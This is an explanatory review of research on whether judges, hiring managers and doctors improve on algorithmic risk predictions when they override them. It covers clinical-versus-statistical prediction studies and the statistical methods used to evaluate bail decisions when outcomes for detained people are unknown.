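# Human overrides of algorithmic predictions in bail, hiring and medicine: what the evidence shows

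## What an override is and what it could add

Courts, employers and hospitals often give decision-makers a statistical prediction about a person and let them follow it or override it. A judge is told how likely a defendant is to miss court, a hiring manager how well an applicant is likely to do, and a doctor how likely a patient is to be having a heart attack. Researchers in economics, computer science, law, criminology and psychology have studied whether people improve on the predictions when they override them. Much of the evidence comes from bail decisions in the United States, partly because missed court dates and new arrests are recorded.

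### One bail case

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a redacted form that a bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city received about a newly arrested defendant. The form rated the defendant's risk of a new arrest before trial at 4 out of 6 and the risk of missing court at 5 out of 6. Those scores led to a recommendation to release the defendant on condition of reporting in person to the pretrial services office. Only a 6 for new arrests would have led to a recommendation to detain.

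The judge could also read on the same form that the defendant was homeless and faced a charge of endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial services officer had added three warnings: the defendant posed a threat to "victim, witness or the community", showed signs of mental illness that might lead to harm, and was already out on pretrial release for similar charges. The officer advised the judge to be harsher than the algorithm.

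The 4 and the 5 are **risk scores**, numbers computed from recorded facts to estimate how likely an outcome is. This city had built a points table from its own past cases, and it used this version from 2016 to early 2020. The table assigns points for factors such as age, prior convictions and pending charges, and the total falls into one of six bands. A clerk could add up the points by hand, but Angelova and colleagues found that the scores predicted misconduct among released defendants nearly as well as a machine-learning model from the 2010s.

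A **recommendation** is the action suggested by applying a cutoff to a risk score. Scores can exist without recommendations. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the state legislature began recommending no money bail in June 2011 for everyone with a low or moderate score. Judges changed their decisions even though the points table used for scoring stayed the same. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, probably because a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame when a release goes wrong.

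Someone also has to choose the cutoff. New York City scores defendants from 0 to 25, with higher scores meaning a more likely return to court, and defendants charged with a violent felony need a higher score to be recommended for release. Yet Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) point out in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that people facing those charges return to court more reliably than others. The city's designers assumed that judges would want more certainty in such cases, which is a view about how bad a mistake would be rather than how likely it is.

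An **override** is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. It is harsh if the judge jails someone recommended for release, such as the homeless defendant, and lenient if the judge releases someone recommended for detention. **Discretion** is the freedom to override in either direction. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override for any reason, and did so in about 12 percent of cases where the recommendation was release and 54 percent where it was detention.

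Some overrides may come from judges who never looked at the algorithm's advice, although the word suggests that they considered and rejected it. In New York between 2021 and 2023, judges followed advice to release without conditions in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases but only 30 percent of violent felony cases. Goh and colleagues could not tell how often the judges had considered the advice.

**Private information** means facts the human can see and the algorithm does not use, whether or not they help predict the outcome. A fact recorded on an official form is still private if the algorithm assigns it no points. Homelessness earned no points in the mid-Atlantic city, so it counts as private information there. In Kentucky's 2011 table, a defendant without a verified local address of at least a year got two extra points, so the score already included much of the same information.

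A judge can easily count the same fact twice, once through the score and again when deciding whether to override it. The mid-Atlantic table already gave points for the defendant's existing pretrial release, so the officer's warning added only that the charges were similar. In New York, Goh and colleagues found that judges were much less likely to follow advice to release people with no current address than people with long-settled addresses, even though the score already counted living situation. They conclude that judges overrate housing instability, which is plausible if the points table gave housing about the right weight.

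**Noise** is variation in decisions that is unrelated to the outcome being predicted. For example, two judges might receive the same form, and one might jail the defendant because an unrelated case went badly that morning. Noise can put the wrong people in jail without changing the overall detention rate. **Bias** is a systematic error in one direction, including different treatment of groups with the same risk. A judge who jails homeless defendants more often than housed defendants with the same real chance of misconduct is biased, even if the judge does so consistently.

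### Who decides in bail, hiring and medicine

Bail decisions come after arrest and before trial, when the law presumes the defendant innocent. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Pretrial Release* lists the usual forms of release, which include release on recognizance, money bail, supervision and electronic monitoring. A defendant released on recognizance promises to return and pays nothing. With money bail, the court sets an amount, and the defendant typically has to put down a deposit, 10 percent in the mid-Atlantic city. Those who cannot pay stay in jail. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

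Bail scores predict failure to appear, rearrest, or some mix of the two. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) defines failure to appear as missing a pretrial hearing when the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Rearrest means a new arrest before the case ends. It is an imperfect measure of crime because police miss many offenses and arrest some innocent people.

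The law determines which outcomes should count. New York judges may consider only what bears on return to court, although the statute also lists factors for them to consider, some with no proven link to attendance. The federal statute quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) covers both appearance and community safety, and requires judges to weigh the evidence against the defendant. A judge may therefore have lawful reasons to override a score for missed court dates that the score does not take into account.

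Courts also differ in how much information the judge has beyond what the algorithm uses. Several states have adopted the Public Safety Assessment statewide. It is a points-based score with nine factors, and the judge makes the final decision. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, judges who use it typically also have details of the alleged offense, the strength of the evidence, and the person's family ties, job and health, and they may hear from lawyers and victims. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge also had the final say, but generally decided from the form before the hearing. The hearing took place by video and lasted under five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended, so the judge had little chance to learn anything from the defendant's demeanor.

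In hiring, a recruiter or manager decides whom to interview and hire. A job test asks applicants to answer questions or complete sample tasks, which the employer scores to predict their performance or length of stay. In resume screening, which happens earlier, a recruiter or a program picks out the written applications worth pursuing. The manager then learns things that the score omits, from interviews, references or a phone call. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) models an ordinary case in which a manager has a ranking of candidates and also knows which of them already have jobs. Employers choose how much discretion to leave the manager, and hiring has no equivalent of the bail statute to define a good hire.

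Medicine involves at least three decisions. A doctor decides whether to order a test, then makes a diagnosis (which condition explains the symptoms and results), then chooses a treatment. Predictions can inform each step, such as the chance that a test will find a blocked artery, that a shadow on a scan is a tumor, or that an untreated patient will have a stroke. Treatment guidelines are published rules, usually from professional bodies, for which patients should get which care. Some work just like a bail recommendation, advising treatment when a risk score is above a cutoff. The doctor can see how ill the patient looks and hear things that never reach the billing data or the chart. The doctor usually decides what to offer, though the patient can refuse it.

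### Why researchers treat these as prediction problems

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) begin *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is.

They put this in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

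dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on Y, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the value that comes from changing Y, which requires knowing the decision's causal effect on Y. The second term is zero for carrying an umbrella, because an umbrella does not change the weather. A rain dance is useful only through its effect on the weather, so its first term is zero. A prediction policy problem is a decision like carrying an umbrella, where only the first term matters.

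Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it does little for a patient who dies within the year. Of about 98,000 patients who had it in 2010, 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted these deaths from 3,305 variables in earlier insurance claims, using a form of regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24 percent died in that period.

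The researchers simulated giving those operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk instead. Nationally, the swap would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived. The prediction cannot determine whether that is a good trade. The surgeons may also have operated on the riskiest patients because those patients were in the most pain. The researchers found that earlier doctor visits, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which is some evidence against this explanation, but insurance claims are a poor measure of pain.

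Bail fits the umbrella picture imperfectly because jail affects the outcome being predicted, since a detained defendant cannot skip court. Researchers get around this by predicting what the defendant would do *if released*, which turns the choice between release and jail back into a prediction problem. This works less well when the court has other options. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of a charity called the Bail Project, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients return to court with the organization's help. If that is right, a homeless defendant's chance of appearing depends partly on whether someone helps them, and a judge who knows that help is available has private information that favors leniency.

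### Three questions that often get mixed up

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates three questions about risk scores in criminal courts. The same questions apply to hiring and medicine.

The usual measure of how well an algorithm predicts is the area under the curve, or AUC. In bail cases, this is the chance that the algorithm ranks a randomly chosen person who missed court as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. Most such tools are simple points-based scores. New York's current tool reached 0.796 on cases from 2022 and 2023. These values are respectable, but they don't measure anything about judges.

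Whether an algorithm predicts better than unaided judges depends on their accuracy as well as its own. The comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

Evidence that humans do better with a prediction than without it doesn't show that they do better than the algorithm alone, though people often use it that way. In an invented example, of a thousand people released, 180 miss court when judges decide alone, 140 when the algorithm decides alone, and 160 when judges decide after seeing the algorithm's score. The score improves the judges' decisions, so the court was right to buy it, but on this outcome the court would do better still without the judges' overrides. Only a result below 140 would be complementarity, where human and algorithm together do better than either alone.

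A better algorithm also does not guarantee a better combined result. Judges may ignore it, and *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* argues that when an employer combines a ranking with other knowledge, some measures of welfare can fall as the ranking becomes more accurate.

### Information or error

One hypothesis is that overrides add information because the human has noticed something true and relevant that the score omits. The rival hypothesis is that they add error by bringing back the noise and bias that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

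Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. They write the human's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for case-specific facts outside the record and ε for distractions such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Overrides carry information if the gain from U is larger than the damage from ε, and error if it is smaller. The result also depends on g, the way a person combines all this. Because points tables are deliberately simple, a judge with no private information could in principle beat one by weighing the recorded facts more sensibly, but could also weigh them worse.

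Both hypotheses fit the case of the homeless defendant. The officer may have had good grounds for the warning about a victim or witness, which a table built on age and prior convictions could not have picked up. Or perhaps "threat" and "homeless" are alarming words that do little to predict who misses court or gets arrested again. The judge might even have accepted both scores as accurate and still chosen jail, being less tolerant of risk than the people who set the cutoff. We can't tell from one case which explanation is right. If the judge had released the defendant and nothing had gone wrong, we would still have learned little, because even people with high scores often come back to court.

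## Contests between experts and formulas with known outcomes

Psychologists and sociologists were testing experts against formulas long before Kentucky began scoring defendants in 1976. They had an expert and a formula predict the same cases, then checked both sets of predictions against what happened. In one of the earliest tests, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each prisoner had and compared this tally with psychiatrists' forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the tally produced a prediction for every prisoner.

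Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, gathered about twenty such contests in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person looks over the facts and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, which later writers often call mechanical, a fixed rule combines the facts the same way every time. The rule matched or beat the experts in almost all of the contests. About ten years later, Meehl could find only one study that the experts had won. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, notes that another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, soon disputed that result.

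Researchers eventually compared experts with formulas in 136 studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) found that formulas almost always did as well as experts or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put their average advantage in accuracy at about 10 percent. Formulas won by a substantial margin in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. Most of the rest were close to ties, where formulas still had the advantage of costing less than experts.

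### Hiring and admissions

The gap is larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. They measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. Formulas had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, while experts' overall judgments had a correlation of 0.28. The figures were 0.31 and 0.16 for performance in training, 0.42 and 0.36 for career advancement, and 0.58 and 0.48 for students' grades. The two methods were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46, for other academic outcomes such as finishing a degree, although the experts' figure comes from only 161 students.

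These formulas were simple. Some were regressions, and several just averaged the applicant's scores. A regression predicts better on the data used to fit it than on new applicants, so Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for this. Under their strictest adjustment, the formulas lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform them on either.

In many of the studies, the experts had information about the applicants that the formula did not use, and they knew the job and the organization. If private information were enough to make up for inconsistent judgment, the experts should have done at least as well as the formula. The results call for some caution because employers usually see performance only for the people they hire. Kuncel and colleagues argue that correcting for this would increase the formula's advantage. But where the experts' own judgments decided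 who was hired, the missing data could include the applicants they were most right to reject.

### Broken legs

Meehl also supplied the classic argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Anyone who then learns that he has just broken his leg should abandon that estimate. The formula has no weight for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data that produced it, but a person can see at once that he is unlikely to go.

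The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to check and its effect is nearly certain. An operation scheduled for the day of a defendant's hearing is similar. Homelessness is different because it is common among defendants, and a points table can include it with a weight based on its measured effect.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions to it, and wrongly overturn more of its predictions than they rightly overturn. As a hypothetical example, suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right and an expert overturns 20 of the 100. The expert has to catch 10 of the formula's 20 mistakes to break even. An expert who picked the 20 cases at random would, on average, fix 4 mistakes and create 16, lowering accuracy from 80 percent to 68.

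People also get poor evidence about whether they were right to override a formula. Dawes points out that they remember the striking case that defied the formula and forget the others. They can also make their own predictions come true, as when a waiter who expects a bad tip gives worse service and then gets the bad tip.

### A formula made from the expert

The formulas described so far were fitted to outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) instead built a formula from the expert's own judgments and tested whether it could predict more accurately than the expert. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping.

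Goldberg used test results from 861 psychiatric patients in seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores from a long personality questionnaire and a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had earlier asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using only those scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression to predict the ratings from the 11 scores, then used the resulting weights to calculate the rating that psychologist would typically give to someone with each patient's scores. The regressions did not use the diagnoses, so each one was a model of the psychologist's judgment. After building all 29 models, Goldberg checked both the ratings and the models against the diagnoses.

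Of the 29 models, 86 percent were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. The margin was small, though. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the average model's predictions.

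Goldberg explained the result with an equation for the psychologist's accuracy, rₐ, and a shorter one for the model's accuracy, rₘ:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

rₘ = G·Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G measures how closely the psychologist's typical weighting agrees with the best weighting. Rₛ measures how consistently the psychologist sticks to the typical weighting. C is above zero if the psychologist's departures from that weighting reflect something true about patients that the best weighted sum leaves out.

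The model is perfectly consistent, so it gains G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) over the psychologist. It also loses any insight in the psychologist's departures from it, which the term with C measures. For the average psychologist, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and the loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The departures contained some insight, but the noise in them lowered accuracy by more than the insight raised it. Kuncel and colleagues reviewed other research of this kind and report that C is typically zero or very small.

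Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings removed much of the same noise. The pooled rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than its own model at 0.33, but it required all 29 psychologists to read every file. The best single psychologist reached 0.39, and a simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled later studies of bootstrapping and found that models of judges beat the judges, especially where the outcome was objective. Economists have since applied the idea to New York bail judges. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74 percent right and their models 72 percent. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72 percent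 of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone predicted 80 percent of the outcomes correctly.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether the model works by capturing the expert's knowledge of how much each fact matters. They chose the weights at random and kept only the direction of each fact, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

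| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (80 Illinois graduate students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon graduate students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
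| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights predicted about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights predicted better in every row. The admissions committee's 0.19 rests on only 23 students, but the pattern holds without that row. The useful human contribution was knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

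Experts can contribute a lot to a prediction by identifying the relevant features, even when they combine those features poorly. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression using the features they had coded did predict survival.

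These findings are old, but most criminal risk scores also use an old design. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because the inputs are a short list of facts such as age and prior record.

### When untrained people matched the algorithm

By contrast, a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid seemed to show people predicting nearly as well as a formula. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Reconstructions of COMPAS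 suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the task had been unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few facts, most of them strongly predictive, and learned after every guess whether they were right. Because 48 percent of the defendants were arrested again, participants also didn't need to adjust for a rare outcome. Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with 645 online participants and gave feedback to a randomly chosen subset.

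With the original cases and feedback, people were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent, nearly the same as in the original study. The researchers then asked about arrests for violent crime, which followed in only 11 percent of cases. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People with feedback reached 83 percent by their last ten cases, and people without it got 60 percent, even though the researchers had repeatedly told everyone how rare such arrests were.

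The 89 percent overstates COMPAS's skill, because predicting that nobody would be arrested scores the same. In the comparison, people badly overestimated the risk, and feedback corrected much of the error. Judges seldom get such feedback. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' estimates and later tell the judges what happened, though they expect this to correct overestimation more easily than poor ranking of defendants by risk.

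One study tested how well participants could rank people on probation in a southwestern state by risk. The people on probation had scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a widely used correctional tool from the 1990s. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, while others read about ten risk factors, including work and drug use. With the short descriptions, participants ranked people about as well as the formulas did. With the longer ones, the half they rated riskiest contained 58 percent of those who were later incarcerated again, compared with the 50 percent expected from a random half. The riskiest half contained 74 percent when ranked by the Level of Service score and 80 percent when ranked by a regression on the same risk factors. The gaps were smaller in a second group, from a midwestern state, with 57 percent for participants, 62 percent for the Level of Service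 score and 66 percent for the regression.

The extra facts improved the regression's predictions but barely improved the participants'. This is evidence against the idea that overrides help because a judge knows more, at least when the additional knowledge can be recorded on a form.

### What a written case leaves out

The participants were members of the public who earned $1 plus an accuracy bonus of up to $5, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Judges have training and far more reason to take care, but they may also fear bad publicity if a release goes wrong, which could lead them to depart from the best prediction.

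The files were also much tidier than real ones. Even the longer descriptions contained only consistent facts relevant to reoffending, with no emotional victim statements or defendants who seemed shifty. Lin and colleagues think this helped the human participants, since people predict better from structured information than from disorganized information.

The controlled design also removed people's best chance to beat the formula. Researchers wrote the descriptions from recorded variables, so participants could not notice an unrecorded fact, such as a broken leg. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients either. Their departures from their own habits could reflect only a subtler reading of the same 11 scores, so a low value of C is weak evidence about what they might have learned by meeting the patients.

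Most of these contests also asked people to predict every case from scratch, whereas someone overriding a score can accept it nearly all the time and step in only when something looks badly wrong. A psychologist who is less accurate than a formula across 861 patients might still be right about the five whose scores she would override.

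## How a study can tell a good override from a bad one

A court can't reliably grade its judges' overrides by counting how often the judge turned out to be right. Some overrides come from caution and have little to do with prediction, and others may serve a legitimate goal that the court's records don't measure. When a judge jails someone against advice to release, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers can partly correct for these problems, but each correction requires an assumption. Even with the best corrections, they can evaluate a judge's overrides only as a group and can't establish whether any single one was right.

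### A different cutoff or a different ranking

Suppose a risk score runs from 1 to 6 and the court recommends jail only for defendants who score 6. One judge also jails everyone who scores 5. She accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk but overrides the recommendation because she is willing to accept less risk. A second judge jails as many people as the court recommends, but he releases some who score 6 and jails some who score 3 instead, because he thinks the algorithm has ranked them wrongly. Only the second judge's overrides test whether a person can predict better than the algorithm.

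Raw misconduct rates mix the two up, because a judge who jails more of the risky defendants will have less misconduct among the rest. A same-rate comparison removes this difference by moving the algorithm's cutoff until the algorithm releases the same share of defendants as the judge. Angelova and colleagues define the effect of a judge's discretion as

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

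where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. A positive difference means that discretion cost accuracy, and a negative one means that discretion improved it. The cautious judge gets exactly zero, since at her release rate the algorithm would have picked the same people.

The judge may have done worse because she weighed the recorded facts badly or because she relied on private information that predicts nothing, and a positive difference is consistent with either. The comparison also holds her release rate fixed, although a judge who came to trust the score might decide to release more people.

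Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that a judge who sets money bail has to predict both how the defendant will behave and whether he can pay. Researchers usually treat the result as a single decision to release or detain, so a defendant who stays in jail because the judge overestimated his savings makes the judge look worse at ranking risk.

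The algorithm's AUC cannot replace this comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a very high AUC would not help judges who already sort defendants perfectly, and one with a low AUC could still improve on judges who release people at random.

Experiments on advice have the same problem of confusing how often people override with which cases they override. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In an invented example, a doctor and an algorithm disagree about 100 patients. The algorithm is right about 60 of them and the doctor about 40, and someone who read the files perfectly could tell which of the two was right about each patient. The doctor follows the algorithm in 50 cases and is right in 56 of the 100. Following it in the best 50 cases would have made the doctor right in 90. The doctor therefore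 loses 10 correct answers by following the algorithm too rarely and 34 by following it for the wrong patients. Experimenters can calculate this only if they record the doctor's own opinion before showing the advice, which courts and hospitals seldom do.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The misconduct rate among defendants the judge released is easy to calculate, because the court recorded what they did. The same rate can't be calculated directly for the algorithm, because it would have released some people she jailed, and they had no chance to miss court. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people whom the decision-maker released, hired or tested.

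Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, encountered this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that made very small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), he recalls that the company could easily check an algorithm that was stricter than its loan officers, because the officers had made the loans and the company had the repayment data. But when the algorithm recommended lending to someone the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment data to check.

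The gap is also one-sided in bail. In a made-up example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 160 (20 percent) offend. The algorithm would also release 800, including 720 of the people the judge released.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 720 people, 130 offend | 80 people, 30 offend |
| Judge detained | 80 people, outcome unknown | 120 people, outcome unknown |

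The judge and the algorithm would release the same 720 people and jail the same 120, so their results can differ only because of the two groups of 80. If none of the 80 people she jailed against the score would have offended, the algorithm's rate is 130 out of 800, or 16.25 percent. If all of them would have, it is 210 out of 800, or 26.25 percent. Her own rate of 20 percent lies between the two, so the court's records alone can't show who did better.

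Of the 80 people the judge released against the score, 30 offended. Her overrides improved accuracy only if more than 30 of the 80 people she jailed in their place would have offended if released.

A study can overstate the harm from a judge's overrides if it measures the algorithm only on the released people it would also have released. Of those 720, 18.1 percent offended, compared with 20 percent of everyone the judge released. But the judge chose those 720 herself, and if she has any skill they are safer than the 80 with low scores whom she held back. Suppose that 25 percent of those 80 would have offended. The algorithm's true rate is then 150 out of 800, or 18.75 percent, and the judge's overrides raised the rate by 1.25 percentage points. Using only the 720 would put the increase at 1.9 points, about 0.7 points too high because of the missing data.

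### Ways to fill the gap

The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is imputation, which assigns each detained person the outcome rate of released people with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on one part of their data, estimated the missing outcomes from a second part, and compared the algorithm with the judges on a third. Keeping the parts separate prevents chance patterns in the training data from also inflating the algorithm's measured performance.

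Imputation assumes that released and detained people who look alike in the data are equally risky. Kleinberg and colleagues show how this can fail with a stylized example in which judges see gang tattoos that the data do not include, and never release a young defendant who has one. Imputation would then give every jailed young defendant the crime rate of young people without gang tattoos, so a plan to release them all would look much safer than it is.

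Imputation in effect assumes that the judge's private information is useless, which is an awkward assumption for a study of overrides. If the information is good, imputation will make the algorithm look better than it is.

Other ways to impute outcomes have other weaknesses. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several, including one that copies the outcomes of the most similar released defendants and one that assumes every detained defendant would have missed court. The second method assumes that judges never jail anyone needlessly. In the example, it would put the algorithm's rate at 26.25 percent and make the judge look much better than the algorithm.

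Some defendants have no released counterparts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that people whom every decision-maker refuses never appear in the outcome data. They propose treating these consistent refusals as evidence of a bad outcome. This is reasonable if the experts are right when they agree, but it cannot expose a mistake they all share. The missing outcomes do not distort a comparison if the algorithm would also jail these defendants, as it would the 120 in the example.

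A better remedy is possible when judges disagree. Many courts assign cases by rota, so a defendant's judge depends on who is working that day. This quasi-random assignment makes the judges' caseloads comparable, at least among cases from the same court and the same kind of shift. Researchers check this by testing whether lenient and strict judges received defendants with similar records. A defendant jailed by a strict judge then has counterparts released by a lenient one.

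*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences. For example, a lenient judge in the same court might also receive 1,000 defendants and release 900. The researcher counts the 100 of these with the highest scores as jailed, which leaves 800, as many as the stricter judge released. Because the lenient judge released all 800, the court knows what each of them did, and the researcher doesn't have to guess. If 150 offended, their rate is 18.75 percent, compared with the stricter judge's 20 percent.

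The 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed remain in jail throughout, however, so contraction tests the algorithm in combination with that judge's own screening. If the judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous people with low scores, the algorithm gets credit for that skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by fitting a model to the people released by the most lenient judges and using it to predict misconduct among people released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger, the people they released would be safer than their recorded data suggest, and the model's predictions for the stricter judges' defendants would be too low.

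Contraction can also only add detentions to a lenient judge's decisions, so it cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

Angelova and colleagues use extrapolation instead. They start with everyone whose score falls below a cutoff, such as the 800 people the algorithm would release. They need to know what share of this group would offend if released. They could measure this directly if a judge had released all of them, but there may be no such judge.

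The researchers therefore plot each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among the people released, and draw a line through the points. In the example, the original judge released 720 of the 800 people in the low-scoring group, or 90 percent, and 130 of those 720 offended, or 18.1 percent. Suppose that judges who released 95 percent of the group had a misconduct rate of 18.4 percent. Extending the line to full release gives a rate of about 18.75 percent, or 150 of the 800 people. The original judge released 130 of those 150, so the other 20 must be among the 80 she jailed, a rate of 25 percent.

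Repeating this at many cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at many release rates. Points tables produce a limited number of distinct scores, so the researchers draw straight lines between the release rates that those scores allow. A cutoff high enough to release everyone gives the average misconduct rate for all defendants. A judge who released people at random would have the same rate, so it is a useful second benchmark.

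Extrapolation assumes that the line continues past the most lenient judge in the data. The result would be misleading if the last few percent of defendants, whom even the most lenient judges jail, were far more dangerous than the rest. The method is therefore safest in courts where many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Its advantage over some older uses of judge assignment is that it does not assume a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would release. In practice, that assumption requires judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct, and studies of overrides are partly meant to measure differences in that ability.

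Chance also affects the results for individual judges. With only a few hundred cases, a judge exactly as accurate as the algorithm would look worse about half the time. Angelova and colleagues adjust for this when they estimate what share of judges do worse than the algorithm, but they consider the estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to rely on.

Could judge assignment give an exact answer without drawing a line? Chen, Li and Mao (2023) work out the conditions in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. They treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Judges must differ in leniency, their assignment must be unrelated to the defendants' risk, and the choice of judge must affect what the court observes only through the decision to release. Let D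 be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 otherwise, Y be 1 if the defendant offends, Z identify the judge, and X stand for the recorded facts. The estimated risk of people with those facts is

Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two judges, the formula estimates risk by dividing the number of extra offenders under the more lenient judge by the number of extra people released. If one judge releases all 800 low-scoring defendants and 150 offend, while another releases 720 and 130 offend, the formula gives 20 divided by 80, or 25 percent. That is correct for the 80 people the judges disagreed about, but the formula is meant to estimate the risk for everyone with the same record. If all 800 look alike on paper, that risk is 150 divided by 800, or 18.75 percent.

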